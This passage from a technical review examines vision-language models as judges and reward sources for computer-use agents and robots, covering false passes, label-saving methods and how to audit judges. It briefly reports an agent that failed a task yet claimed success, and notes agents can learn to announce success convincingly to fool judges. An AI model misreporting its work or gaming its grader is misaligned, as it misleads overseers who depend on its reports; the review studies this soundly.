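| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 22 | 10 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 13 | 14 | 15 |

The two-step method removed between a third and a half of these models' false passes and added fewer false fails. Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer barely helped. On failed runs from VisualWebArena, a web benchmark, a single answer was right only 48% of the time, so a vote usually repeated the mistake.

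Scripts that reject real successes make a judge seem too lenient. Andrade and colleagues corrected clear errors in the VisualWebArena scripts, and the new versions agreed almost perfectly with a separate set of human labels. The scripts for OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, have the same weakness. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two researchers rechecked one agent's OSWorld runs. They agreed that 34 of the runs the scripts had marked as failures were successes, and they found no failures among the runs the scripts had passed. So the measured bias on OSWorld is probably somewhat too high.

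Human labels confirm the bias. Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges on their 1,019 runs, and the judges accepted false claims of success far more often than they rejected real successes. On 284 especially hard runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge was right 52% of the time, close to chance.

This is partly because judges trust the agent's own account. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. They also tested GPT-4o mini as a judge without screenshots or the structure of the page, which left it little except what the agent had written and done. Of the runs it accepted, 60.7% were successes, compared with 64.5% when it saw the final screenshot, so the screenshot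 evidently had little influence on its verdicts. Hiding the agent's reasoning does not fully solve the problem, because the judges tested by Andrade and colleagues showed the bias even without seeing that reasoning.

Some judges are too strict rather than too lenient. With GPT-5.2, all three judges in the in-house test rejected successes more often than they accepted failures. On a set of difficult runs that people had labelled for *SeekJudge*, GPT-5.5 was stricter than a human expert. It recognised 70% of the successes, compared with the expert's 84%, and 87% of the runs it accepted were real successes, compared with 80% for the expert. Because a judge can err in either direction, developers need to measure both error rates on runs from the agent it will judge.

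Agreement bias also makes a judge less useful to an agent during a task. Andrade and colleagues had a judge check runs in progress so that the agent could correct its mistakes. On VisualWebArena, the agent succeeded 45% of the time alone, 46% with an ordinary judge and 54% with the two-step judge. A simulated robot arm that had to hang up a tool succeeded 24% of the time alone, 16% with the ordinary judge and 32% with the two-step judge, so the ordinary judge apparently made the robot worse.

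### Agents trained on the verdicts

Wan and colleagues made the most direct comparison between VLM verdicts and checking scripts as training rewards. They trained two agents with GRPO on OSWorld tasks in a web browser, a slide editor and the operating system, changing only the source of the reward. Their own judge, SeekJudge, is a 9-billion-parameter model that searches a written timeline of the run and examines one screenshot at a time. CUAJudge and OS-Themis are earlier VLM judges. The table shows success rates in percent on tasks the agents had not trained on. Checking scripts measured success for every agent, including those trained on VLM verdicts.

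| Reward during training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Checking scripts | 22.9 | 30.2 |
| CUAJudge | 24.5 | 25.1 |
| OS-Themis | 22.5 | 25.6 |
| SeekJudge | 28.0 | 31.6 |

Averaged over both agents, training with SeekJudge beat training with the scripts by 3.3 points, nearly three times the standard error. The lead is surprising because scripts also graded the test. The order was reversed on the practice tasks, where the Qwen agent trained on script rewards led 56% to 49%. That agent had only 12 to 24 practice tasks in each area, so it may have learned what those particular scripts accepted.

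SeekJudge's lead may come from more accurate verdicts, but it could also come from more detailed scoring. A script returns pass or fail, while SeekJudge grades the whole run and adds credit for good individual steps. When every attempt at a task fails, the script gives GRPO no training signal, but SeekJudge can still rank the attempts. A script with partial credit might have closed the gap. The choice of judge also matters, since the other two judges both did about as well as the scripts with one agent and about five points worse with the other.

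On phone tasks, rule-based rewards worked better than a VLM judge's. In *GSAR* (2026), an agent that started at 26.7% on AndroidWorld reached 30.2% after training on the judge's rewards and 32.8% after training on rule-based ones, so the judge's rewards produced a little over half as much improvement. Another judge in that study, StepCritic, rarely rejected good steps but often accepted bad ones, and the agents trained on its rewards were less stable and less reliable.

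Improving the judge can improve the agent without changing the training algorithm. For the phone agent in *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), the developers replaced a single overall verdict with a list of conditions, tied each condition to a particular screenshot, and judged every run five times. The agent's success rate rose from 72.5% to 77.4%. The report attributes the gain to more consistent measurement. But the new rules also required a run to meet every condition, while the old rules required only one, so fewer false passes could explain much of the gain.

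A developer who knows a judge's error rates can also correct the reward. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, did this for a judge that sees only the final screenshot. If $v$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, $f$ is the false-pass rate and $m$ the false-fail rate, the standard correction is

$$\tilde r = \frac{v - f}{1 - f - m}$$

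With $f = 0.15$ and $m = 0.10$, the reward is 1.13 for a pass and −0.20 for a fail. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.13 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 1 for a successful run and 0.15 × 1.13 − 0.85 × 0.20 = 0 for a failed run, as with a perfect judge. The correction makes no difference in GRPO, which already subtracts the group's average and rescales the result. The correction also assumes a fixed false-pass rate, but an agent can raise that rate by learning to announce success convincingly.

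## Can a few human labels make a cheap judge good enough?

Sumyk and Kosovan's correction adjusts the reward for a judge's known error rates but leaves the judge unchanged. A small number of better labels could do more. A person can answer the comparisons that a cheap judge is likely to get wrong, or a developer can use the labels to train the judge.

### Keep, flip or ask

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents ROVED, a method that combines a fast labeller with an accurate one. An embedding model labels every pair of segments, and a slower "oracle", either a person or a VLM, labels a small share of them. The embedding model, LIV, works like CLIP but was trained on videos of people in kitchens. ROVED measures how similar each image in a segment is to the task description, adds up the similarity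 scores, and prefers the segment with the higher total.

These labels can be very poor. Liu and colleagues tested LIV as a baseline for their own labeller, VLP, on 100 pairs per task. LIV agreed with a scripted teacher on 97% of pairs for closing a door, 39% for closing a drawer and 16% for opening a window. Reversing every answer on the window task would raise agreement to 84%, so a few correct labels can be very useful if they show that most of a judge's answers on a task are reversed.

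ROVED uses the oracle's labels to train the reward model and to adapt LIV. It keeps LIV unchanged but adds two small networks on top, one for images and one for text, and trains them on the oracle's preferences. The image network also learns to predict which action the robot took between two consecutive images. This task needs no labels because the robot's actions are already recorded.

To decide which of LIV's labels to trust, ROVED compares them with the reward model's own predictions. It measures the disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a label with a clear winner is simply $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to that label. There are three possible outcomes:

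- If the divergence is below a lower threshold, ROVED keeps LIV's label.
- If it is above $3 \ln 10$, or about 6.9, ROVED reverses the label. This happens only when $p$ is below 1 in 1,000.
- If it is in between, the pair is a candidate for the oracle, as long as there are oracle labels left in the budget.

The lower threshold comes from RIME, an earlier method for learning from unreliable preferences. Suppose the reward model fits every correct label with a loss of at most $\rho$. It then gives each correct label a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$ for the wrong one. The divergence of a wrong label is therefore at least

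$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, a wrong label has a probability of at most 0.095 and a divergence of at least 2.35. ROVED adds a margin to this minimum. The margin depends on how widely the divergences vary and shrinks during training, so the filter is looser at first. If the margin is 1, the threshold is 3.35, and ROVED keeps every label with a probability above 0.035 under the reward model.

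In this example, the pairs in the middle band, which Ghosh and colleagues call uncertain, are those where the reward model's prediction clearly contradicts LIV's label. When the reward model gives both options in a pair an even chance of being preferred, the divergence is only 0.69, so ROVED accepts LIV's label without querying the oracle. That may be sensible while the reward model has learned little, but the oracle doesn't necessarily label the pairs that would improve the reward model most.

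Reversing labels probably contributes little. The reward model already gives the reversed label a probability of over 99.9%, so training on it changes almost nothing. The main benefit comes from removing the original label, which would have pushed the reward model strongly in the wrong direction.

### How many labels ROVED saves

Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight Meta-World tasks, running each five times. The reward model trained on 30,000 labels in total, and the oracle supplied more of them on harder tasks. Training began with 250 oracle labels. After every 3,000 steps, ROVED labelled 128 new pairs with LIV and sent up to 32 uncertain pairs to the oracle. At 32 per round, a budget of 2,500 oracle labels would last about 70 rounds, or 211,000 steps.

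The main baseline was PEBBLE with all its labels from the oracle. ROVED matched it with about half as many oracle labels on most tasks. It used 63.5% fewer for pressing a button, 66.6% fewer for sweeping an object into a hole and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. These percentages are rough, because they compare a few chosen label counts rather than the smallest number each method needs. Rewards taken directly from LIV, with no oracle labels, failed.

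Adjusting LIV was essential. When Ghosh and colleagues left it unadjusted, or adjusted it without the action-prediction task, the agent's success rate rose at first and then fell. The oracle labels come early, when the agent still performs poorly, but LIV must later judge much better behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues think that learning how actions change the scene helps LIV handle that shift.

The rule for choosing which pairs the oracle labels also mattered, but perhaps less. Agents did worse when the oracle labelled random pairs, though they could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of oracle labels. So part of the reduction in oracle labels comes from having thousands of labels from the vision-language model and a way to improve them, regardless of which pairs the oracle labels.

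Reusing an adjusted LIV also reduced the number of labels needed for later tasks. Ghosh and colleagues used the version from opening a door to train a robot to open a drawer, and the version from closing a window to train it to open one. ROVED then matched PEBBLE with 75% to 90% fewer oracle labels, in the best case with 2,500 instead of 25,000. Ghosh and colleagues call these savings cumulative, but the figures seem to count only the labels for the second task. The method would therefore suit a laboratory with many related tasks better than someone with only one.

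In a separate test on a few tasks, Gemini-1.5-Pro served as the oracle. ROVED did as well as RL-VLM-F or better with 10,000 Gemini queries instead of 20,000. Each query took about 5 seconds, while LIV needed less than 0.009 seconds per label. LIV is therefore about 550 times faster, though Ghosh and colleagues claim it is over 1,000 times faster. Labelling as a whole is only about twice as fast, because 10,000 Gemini queries still take about 14 hours, compared with 28 hours for 20,000.

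The segments in this test were single images, so the reward model, as in RL-VLM-F, gave every label at least a 12% chance. If the filter's threshold was the same as in the other experiments, ROVED could never have reversed a label here.

### Who was the oracle?

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) had already described the same basic method, under the name PrefVLM, and tested it on five tasks. Despite its name, PrefVLM also uses LIV, an embedding model, to label the pairs. The paper reports that PrefVLM did as well with 1,000 "human" labels as PEBBLE did with 2,000, but it doesn't describe any labellers, their instructions or the time they took. The 2026 paper replaces "human" with "oracle" and identifies the oracle only for the Gemini test.

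The labels for the PEBBLE baselines almost certainly came from a scripted teacher. One of the baselines used 25,000 labels in each of five runs. At 4 seconds per comparison, people would have needed about 140 hours to label the pairs for that baseline alone.

This matters more for ROVED than for a method that picks pairs at random. The filter selects pairs that are hard for LIV to label, and a person, unlike a scripted teacher, may struggle with them too, since a hidden gripper or two nearly identical attempts could also be hard for a person to see. Harder pairs would take longer to label and produce more mistakes, and ROVED would then adjust LIV to fit those mistakes. The reported 50% to 80% reduction is in scripted answers, so the reduction in human time could be smaller. Measuring it would require real labellers.

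### Errors that never reach the oracle

ROVED uses the reward model to check LIV's labels, but the reward model was trained mostly on those labels. When 2,500 of 30,000 labels come from the oracle, LIV supplies the other 92%. The reward model can therefore learn a mistake that LIV makes consistently, and the filter will then treat the wrong label as correct because the two agree.

Suppose LIV gives high scores to images in which the gripper is close to the drawer handle, whether or not the drawer is open. After training on thousands of such labels, the reward model also ranks a hovering gripper above a half-open drawer, with a probability of 0.9. The divergence between LIV's label and this prediction is only 0.11, so ROVED keeps the label and doesn't send the pair to the oracle. If LIV then labels a similar pair correctly and the reward model gives that label a probability of 0.0005, ROVED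 will reverse the correct label.

The 2025 experiments included a version with the filter but no human labels, and its agents barely improved. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the reward model learned from LIV's bad labels and the filter then amplified the errors. The 250 initial human labels in the full method matter because they give the reward model information that doesn't come from LIV. They can't cover behaviour that the agent discovers later, though, such as holding a hand between the camera and an object.

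A simple safeguard would be to send the oracle a random sample of the labels that the filter accepted. If 20% of the accepted labels were wrong, 100 checks would reveal about 20 mistakes. More oracle labels from the middle band would reveal none of these mistakes, because the filter never sends those pairs to the oracle.

Research on language models suggests another way to choose which comparisons people should label. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2025) learned which comparisons to give to people and which to a language model. Reward models trained on the mixture scored 7% to 13% higher than those trained on either source alone on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two written answers. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity.

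Choosing pairs for human labeling by what they contain can catch mistakes that the cheap judge makes confidently. In robotics, people might label every pair in which the gripper hides the object or two similar objects are within reach, whatever the judge's answer. Someone would first have to find out which features make the judge unreliable, so this approach also depends on checking labels that looked fine.

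The oracle here doesn't have to be a person. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), a fast reward model for text passes its uncertain cases to a slower language model. This helps when the slower model is clearly more accurate, but a robot's camera images could easily mislead both an embedding model and a VLM. If the object is out of view, for example, both models would have to guess.

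### Pairs whose order is already known

Developers can also label data before the agent exists. If they can make pairs of videos designed so that one is known to be better, a judge can learn from the pairs without anyone comparing the videos. VLP, the CLIP-based labeller from Liu and colleagues, learned entirely this way.

They used the scripted controllers that come with Meta-World to generate 32 expert, 32 half-finished and 32 random attempts at each of the benchmark's 50 tasks, or 4,800 in total. GPT-4V wrote many versions of each instruction. The preferences then follow from fixed rules:

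- If both videos show the task in the instruction, the more complete attempt wins.
- If only one video shows that task, it wins, even if it contains random movement and the other shows an expert doing something else.
- If neither video shows that task, the result is a tie.

After training on 45 tasks, VLP labelled pairs from the other five and agreed with the scripted teacher 97.4% of the time. CLIP without this training agreed on 57.4% of the same pairs. Training took about six hours on one graphics card, so it takes little compute to get a much better judge, at least within one simulator.

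The test pairs were probably easy to judge, because Liu and colleagues divided each task's recordings into two clusters and took one clip from each, which favours pairs that look different. VLP may also have been trained on few of the close comparisons that matter late in an agent's training, since its three grades don't determine which of two half-finished attempts is better.

The rule for videos of different tasks is also questionable. Given the instruction to open a drawer, a person would probably rate a robot waving its arm near a drawer and a robot expertly opening a window about equally. The rule requires VLP to prefer the waving arm. VLP can learn to do so just by detecting a drawer in the picture, because most Meta-World tasks have their own objects.

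Another of their tests suggests that VLP's labels depend little on some details of the instruction. Accuracy was 97.0% when the instruction gave an object the wrong colour, the same as with the right colour. Liu and colleagues count this as good generalisation. Ignoring colour does no harm in a scene with one button, but if the robot had to choose between a red button and a green one, a judge that ignored colour would reward it for pressing either.

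People never label pairs for VLP, but the rules reflect human judgement. Meta-World's developers wrote the controllers, which define what an expert attempt looks like. Liu and colleagues divided each task into stages and decided that finishing half of them is better than random movement. Those decisions are uncontroversial for closing a drawer, but they would be much harder to make for folding a shirt neatly or walking with a natural gait.

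### Robometer's million videos

*Robometer* extends this idea from a simulator to real robots. The judge is a VLM with 4 billion parameters, trained on over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robots. At each frame of a video, it estimates how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. When given two videos, it also picks the better one.

An agent trained with Robometer receives the progress estimates as its reward, and the comparisons are used to improve those estimates. Progress labels are easy to make for a successful recording, since a frame halfway through can count as 50% complete. A failed attempt can't be labeled this way, because the robot may get close, drop the object and start again. But a successful attempt is still better than a failed one, so comparing the two allows failures to be used in training.

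Robometer tested this on videos from six robot setups that were not in the training data. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one, to measure how well the model's rewards ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts. The model scored 0.31 with progress labels alone. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and including failed attempts in the comparisons raised it to 0.64.

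Showing the model both videos together also helped. A version that scored each video separately and compared the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula reached only 0.33. The team suggests that the model can compare the videos directly when shown both, while separate scores only work if it uses the same scale for every video.

In *Beyond Human Feedback*, an invited talk at the machine learning conference ICML, Zhang describes Robometer as "trained entirely from automatically generated preferences".

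Zhang is one of its developers. The program assembled the pairs automatically, but the order within many of them comes from a decision a person had made earlier.

| Pair | Winner | What the label depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration and failed attempt | Demonstration | A human operator having completed the task |
| Two attempts from RoboArena | Higher progress score | A score that a person gave |
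| Two attempts from SOAR, a set of automatic recordings | Attempt marked successful | One VLM's verdict, checked by another VLM |
| Demonstration and simulated copy with random errors added | Demonstration | The errors having made the copy fail |
| Videos of two different tasks | Video that matches the instruction | The description attached to each video |
| Demonstration and rewound copy | Forward version | Rewinding having undone the progress |

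The SOAR recordings were labeled automatically, without people, and the labels were so unreliable that the Robometer team used another VLM to filter the recordings, which removed 45% of them. The team developed the filter's prompt on a small set that people had checked by hand.

Deciding when each task ended was one of the most efficient uses of human judgement. Operators often kept recording after the task was finished, so the last frame is not a reliable sign of when the robot succeeded. For each source of data, the team watched 10 recordings, marked when the task was completed and set one cutoff for the whole source. This took about two minutes per source, or a little over an hour for the 36 sources listed. However, a badly chosen cutoff shifts the progress labels of every recording from that source in the same direction.

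Rewinding contributed more than either of the other two ways of making pairs. Without rewound videos, Kendall's tau fell from 0.64 to 0.48, compared with 0.56 without pairs of different tasks and 0.59 without lower-quality attempts. A rewound video shows progress being undone, which often happens while an agent is learning but almost never in a demonstration. But some actions, such as stirring a pot, are still correct when played backwards, so some of these labels penalise good behaviour.

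### How good the trained judge is

Robometer scored 82.5% on pairs of videos of different quality, while RL-VLM-F's final-frame prompting scored 55.5%. Robometer's training probably explains only part of this gap. Robometer was given eight frames from each video, while GPT-5-mini, the judge in the RL-VLM-F test, was given only the last frame. GPT-5-mini could also abstain, and abstentions apparently counted as mistakes.

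Robometer picked the video that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time when the two videos showed different tasks. But it had trouble telling one drawer from another in the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues. These results are compatible because two tasks drawn at random usually involve different objects or movements. Training on such pairs teaches a judge to distinguish a towel from a spoon, but few of the pairs require it to distinguish two drawers in the same cabinet.

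Robometer's rewards were good enough to train a real robot arm. The initial policy moved a bowl from a dish rack to the table in 20% of attempts. After about 40 minutes of practice, it succeeded 85% of the time with Robometer's rewards and 55% with RoboReward's. RoboReward often gave the full reward for moving the wrong object. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the improvement over the initial policy is too large to be luck. A person still had to put the objects back after each attempt.

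A judge could also be trained on its own reasoning. It would compare a demonstration with a rewound or damaged copy, explain its choice, and then train only on the explanations that led to the right answer. No person would have to label the pairs. But with two options, half of all random guesses would be right, so some of the explanations it trains on would be nonsense. If developers kept only the pairs that the judge gets right in both orders, a quarter of random guesses would still pass. The judge would also learn only about the kinds of damage the developers thought of, and a robot may fail in other ways.

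### Which test to believe

Developers usually test general-purpose judges on pairs of written answers. RewardBench does this for text, and VL-RewardBench does it for questions about images. Neither tests how well a judge can follow a robot's movements, so a high score on either is weak evidence that a VLM can supervise a robot.

Even tests on robot videos can give conflicting results. The table shows average rating errors from the Robometer paper on the RoboReward benchmark, where lower is better.

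| Judge | Average error |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B without special training | 1.03 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.85 |
| Robometer, trained only on RoboReward's data | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.69 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.67 |

The first three judges use the same underlying VLM, so training clearly helped, and Robometer's training method produced a better judge than RoboReward's from the same data. But GPT-5-mini was better than all three without special training. The order was reversed on the six new robot setups, where GPT-5-mini, asked to estimate progress from shuffled frames, had a Kendall's tau of only 0.19, compared with 0.55 for Robometer trained on RoboReward's data. The Robometer paper attributes the difference to the benchmark's coarse five-point scale and its focus on the final frame. The prompt may also have hurt GPT-5-mini's performance.

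Further training on a new collection of about 11,000 successes and failures raised Robometer's Kendall's tau from 0.44 to 0.79, using a method that needs only one graphics card. This may be the most useful result for someone with a particular robot. The underlying VLM, trained on the same recordings without Robometer's earlier training, reached only 0.07, so labels from the new setting were far more useful to a judge that had already learned to compare robot videos. But 11,000 recordings is more than a few, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement a few hundred would have brought.

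## When is real human feedback still needed?

A laboratory can now train a robot arm to open a drawer without asking people to compare video clips of its attempts. Success is easy to see, almost everyone agrees on what it means, and mistakes do little harm. Human feedback is harder to replace when people want different things, when the video leaves out something important, or when a wrong label could lead to injury.

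### When the preference belongs to one person

Two people who both want a mug on the table may disagree about how fast the robot should carry it or whether it should use a coaster. A VLM has learned what people generally like, but its labels can't reflect one user's dislike of sudden movements unless it gets that information. The user could state the preference once and let the VLM apply it to thousands of comparisons.

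*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot policies rather than judges, but it shows which preferences a machine can check. It used 37 preferences written for a simulated robot arm. A program measured speed and distance from the recorded movements, and a VLM checked visible details, such as whether the gripper held a mug by its handle. Each attempt scored 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for following the preference, and a failed task always scored 0. The table shows average scores, in percent, for π0.5, a ready-made policy that follows written instructions.

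| Kind of preference | Example | Before training on preferences | After training | After training, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Slow down | 24.4 | 85.4 | 43.4 |
| Skill | Pick up by the handle | 25.0 | 76.7 | 26.9 |
| User profile | Prefers dairy products | 19.1 | 85.2 | 20.6 |

Before it was trained on demonstrations of each motion preference, the policy completed 97.5% of the tasks that came with one but ignored the preferences. Its score was about 24.4, a quarter of 97.5, as if every success had earned the lowest grade above zero. The training fixed this in familiar layouts, but scores fell again in new ones, largely because the arm often failed the task itself.

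A robot can learn a stated preference without its user comparing any clips. But Li and colleagues included only preferences that fit in a sentence and that a program could measure, and they excluded any that depended on subjective judgement. Their survey asked 15 people how plausible the preferences were and how natural the demonstrations looked. It did not ask users whether a robot had followed their own wishes. The results therefore support skipping user comparisons for a preference like "hold it by the handle", but they don't settle whether a robot could learn "don't make me nervous" the same way.

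Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a judge in *RobotEQ 3.0*. They gave 20 people a 78-item questionnaire about personality, trust in robots and similar traits, and kept the ten whose answers differed most. For each of 1,800 scenes, all ten chose the robot actions they would prefer from a list of five. Eighteen open VLMs then tried to predict each person's choices, with and without information from that person's questionnaire. This information raised the models' overall scores by 2 to 17 percentage points.

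Those gains are weaker evidence than they look. Zhang and colleagues reported the best-performing selection of questionnaire information for each combination of person and model, which favours the profiles. The scoring rule is a bigger problem. Half of the score depends on whether the model named at least one action that the person chose, and the other half on how far the two sets of actions overlap. People chose 2.24 actions on average, so a model that always named all five would score roughly 77% to 81%, depending on how those choices were spread, while the best model scored 74.8% with profiles. In the paper's worked example, most models named one action without the profile, and the prediction made with the profile contained three. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from naming more actions rather than from predicting the person's choices better.

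A VLM may learn more from a person's real choices than from a personality profile. Zhang and colleagues also had a stronger model study 100 of a person's answers alongside a VLM's wrong predictions and write advice for that VLM. On 850 other scenes, the advice raised scores by a further 1 to 9 points for the five models tested. The same doubt about the scoring rule applies here. Even if the gain is real, the person still has to supply 100 answers, twice as many as the 50 comparisons used to teach PEBBLE's hopper a backflip.

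People can also show their preferences by acting on them. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 30 people driving through 20 simulated traffic scenarios with a steering wheel and pedals, then trained a driving policy with a reward for driving as a given person had. In user studies, people could recognise the results as each driver's own style. This method captures habits that a driver might never put into words, and nobody has to compare clips. But it may capture the wrong thing, since someone who drives briskly may want to be driven gently.

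*On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024) describes a VLM in a real car that stored people's feedback and used it to adjust later driving. The system reduced how often people took over the controls by up to 76.9%. Although that figure is the best case, it supports having the VLM apply a person's preferences while the person continues to correct it.

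Many expectations are widely shared. Most people, for example, don't want a robot to cut between two friends who are talking. *VLM-Social-Nav* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used a VLM's guidance to score possible movements for a small wheeled robot in four real settings, and participants in a user study rated its behaviour as the most socially acceptable of the methods compared. A VLM can probably supply such common courtesies by itself, but people are still needed to check whether it has. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), a survey, lists only a few real-world robot benchmarks, and one of these uses human ratings to decide whether the robot met social expectations.

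### When goals pull against each other

A walking robot should keep to the commanded speed, stay level and move smoothly. If one gait is faster and another steadier, watching them isn't enough to tell which is better. Someone has to decide how much steadiness to trade for speed.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, kept that decision separate from the labelling. They trained a simulated four-legged robot on labels from GPT-5-mini, which read numerical records of the robot's movements and saw no images. It compared each pair of walks three times, once for speed, once for stability and once for smoothness. The reward model learned a separate score $\sigma$ for each goal, and on flat ground the researchers combined them as

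$$\sigma = 1.5\,\sigma_{\text{speed}} + 1.0\,\sigma_{\text{stability}} + 0.1\,\sigma_{\text{smoothness}}$$

The robot's reward at each step was the change in $\sigma$ since the step before.

Suppose gait $A$ scores 2.0 for speed and 1.0 for stability, gait $B$ scores 1.5 and 1.6, and they are equally smooth. With the weights above, $A$ wins 4.0 to 3.85, but with equal weights for speed and stability, $B$ wins 3.1 to 3.0. The winner changes even though the judge has made no mistake. A judge that is only asked "which walk is better?" must choose its own weights, and we can't tell from its answer what they were.

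Separate questions also seem to be easier to answer. When GPT-5-mini gave one overall answer, it agreed with a hand-written expert reward on 63% of 100 pairs. When Chen and colleagues gave it a separate prompt for each goal and took the majority of its repeated answers, it agreed on 88% of pairs for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. The comparison somewhat favors the separate questions, because they checked each of those answers against only the matching part of the expert reward, but checked the overall answer against all of it, including terms such as the force in the joints.

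The researchers chose the weights. They raised the weight for smoothness to 0.25 on stairs and obstacles to prevent stumbling, so the method still needed some tuning for each terrain, even though they describe it as eliminating that tuning. They also wrote trade-offs into the prompts, such as preferring a robot that doesn't stumble even if it moves slightly less smoothly. The resulting robots did at least as well as robots trained on the expert reward. But the main measure was how closely they followed the commanded speed, which is one of the three goals, so we can't tell from it whether an owner would have preferred a slower, steadier walk.

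A language model can also set the weights in a reward. In *Drive My Way*, it infers the weights for safety, efficiency and comfort from the traffic scene and the passenger's words, such as "I'm late for work", so the passenger doesn't have to choose numbers. But the model can't determine from that sentence how much extra risk the passenger would accept, and pedestrians have no say in the weights. Even the minimum time to collision depends on the instruction, so a person should at least decide how low that minimum may go.

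When a task and a preference conflict and it is unclear which has priority, a robot may satisfy neither. Li and colleagues gave a policy a task and a preference that were incompatible. It completed the task in 33% of attempts, followed the preference in 29% and did neither in 38%. They gave the task priority when scoring, which is sensible, but a user who asks for a hot drink and also asks the robot never to carry hot liquids may well want the preference to come first.

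### What the images leave out

A video of a robot opening a drawer may look perfect even if the gripper bends the handle. Video often doesn't show force, heat, a loosened hinge, or a change to a file that the agent never opened on screen. A VLM that judges only the video will give the same label to a gentle pull and a damaging one.

In SPEAR's real-robot experiment, Wu and colleagues kept the arm in a safe area and penalised it for pushing against obstacles, because the VLM's preferences did not capture such contact. The penalty used the robot's own position data instead of a force sensor. Each command moved the gripper by at most 2 centimetres, and the reward fell if an obstacle stopped the gripper from completing the movement.

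Judging force calls for better measurement rather than human labels, because a person who watches the same video can't see force either. If the information is recorded as numbers, a program or a language model can use it, as GPT-5-mini did when it picked out the smoother walk from movement data. Li and colleagues similarly told their VLM to answer "unverifiable" instead of guessing speed or acceleration from still frames, and measured those quantities from the recorded trajectory.

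Human feedback becomes useful again when people experience the results of an agent's actions directly. A passenger feels the braking, and someone who uses the drawer the next day notices that it sticks. Sensors could record the deceleration, but a person must still judge when it becomes unpleasant. *Drive My Way* counts a ride as comfortable when steering and acceleration stay below set limits, but those limits are guesses until passengers have experienced such rides.

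People also have to discover which hidden outcomes matter. For example, someone must foresee or observe the danger of an agent pressing too hard before anyone can add a penalty for it. Once the penalty is in place, training can apply it without further human input.

### High stakes and unfamiliar settings

A judge's wrong preference wastes some practice if the robot is learning to push a toy ball, but could injure someone if the robot lifts patients. A small test will probably miss rare, serious errors. If a judge makes errors at rate $p$, the chance that $n$ random checks find none is $(1-p)^n$. With 200 checks, that chance is still 5% when $p$ is 1.5%. A judge that passes all 200 could therefore be making 150 serious errors in every 10,000 labels. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks without an error.

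A model that has matched people's judgements in other settings may not match them in an unfamiliar one. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) repeated three studies of how people judge robots' behaviour. GPT-4's answers correlated strongly with people's in two of them. The third tested whether people judge the same action differently when a robot performs it instead of a human, and nearly all the correlations between models and people were weak in that study. VLMs that received video did worse than models that received only text, and described fewer than half of the videos correctly. These models are old, and newer ones would surely describe more of the videos correctly, but the uneven results are still a reason not to assume that success on one kind of social judgement carries over to another.

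Li and colleagues advise against replacing human evaluation with their automatic scores in safety-critical settings. The case for human feedback here rests more on caution than on measurement. Human labellers also make rare mistakes, and a person who has never seen a surgical robot may know less about it than a VLM, so a panel of ordinary labellers is a poor safeguard. It makes more sense to have qualified people decide which actions are forbidden, enforce those limits outside the learned reward, as SPEAR did with its safe area, and test the finished agent before it works near anyone. The VLM can then supply preferences among the permitted actions.

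### How to check a judge

Developers who rely on VLM labels need to know how often those labels are wrong on their own robot. They can find out with a modest amount of human work.

The first step is to draw a random sample of the labels the agent is learning from. Pairs chosen because they look interesting, or because the VLM was unsure, would give the wrong overall error rate. People then label the sampled pairs without seeing the VLM's answers. They need the same instructions as the VLM and the same option to abstain. They should also get a better view than the VLM had, if one exists, because a person with the same blind spot would confirm the VLM's mistakes.

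Suppose people label 200 pairs and the VLM agrees on 180 of them, or 90%. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.042$$

or about 4 percentage points, so the true agreement probably lies between 86% and 94%. Halving the margin would take 800 pairs. At 5 seconds a pair, 200 labels take 17 minutes, and at 30 seconds they take 100 minutes. Even with three people on every pair, this is a small job compared with labelling the whole training run.

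The next step is to sort the 20 disagreements by what the images show. For example, the gripper might hide the object in 30 of the 200 pairs, and those 30 might include 12 of the disagreements. The VLM would then disagree with people on 40% of the hidden-object pairs but fewer than 5% of the others, a difference that isn't visible in the overall agreement rate of 90%. With only 30 hidden-object pairs, the 40% has a margin of error of about 18 points, so people should label more of them. With 100 such pairs in total, the margin would be about 10 points.

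The direction of the errors also matters. If all 12 favour a gripper that hovers over the object, the agent can learn to hover. If errors were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 12 going the same way would be about 1 in 2,000, so even 12 errors would be strong evidence of a bias. Order bias is easier to detect because the test takes no human time. The developer sends every audited pair to the VLM again with the images swapped and counts how often the preferred image changes.

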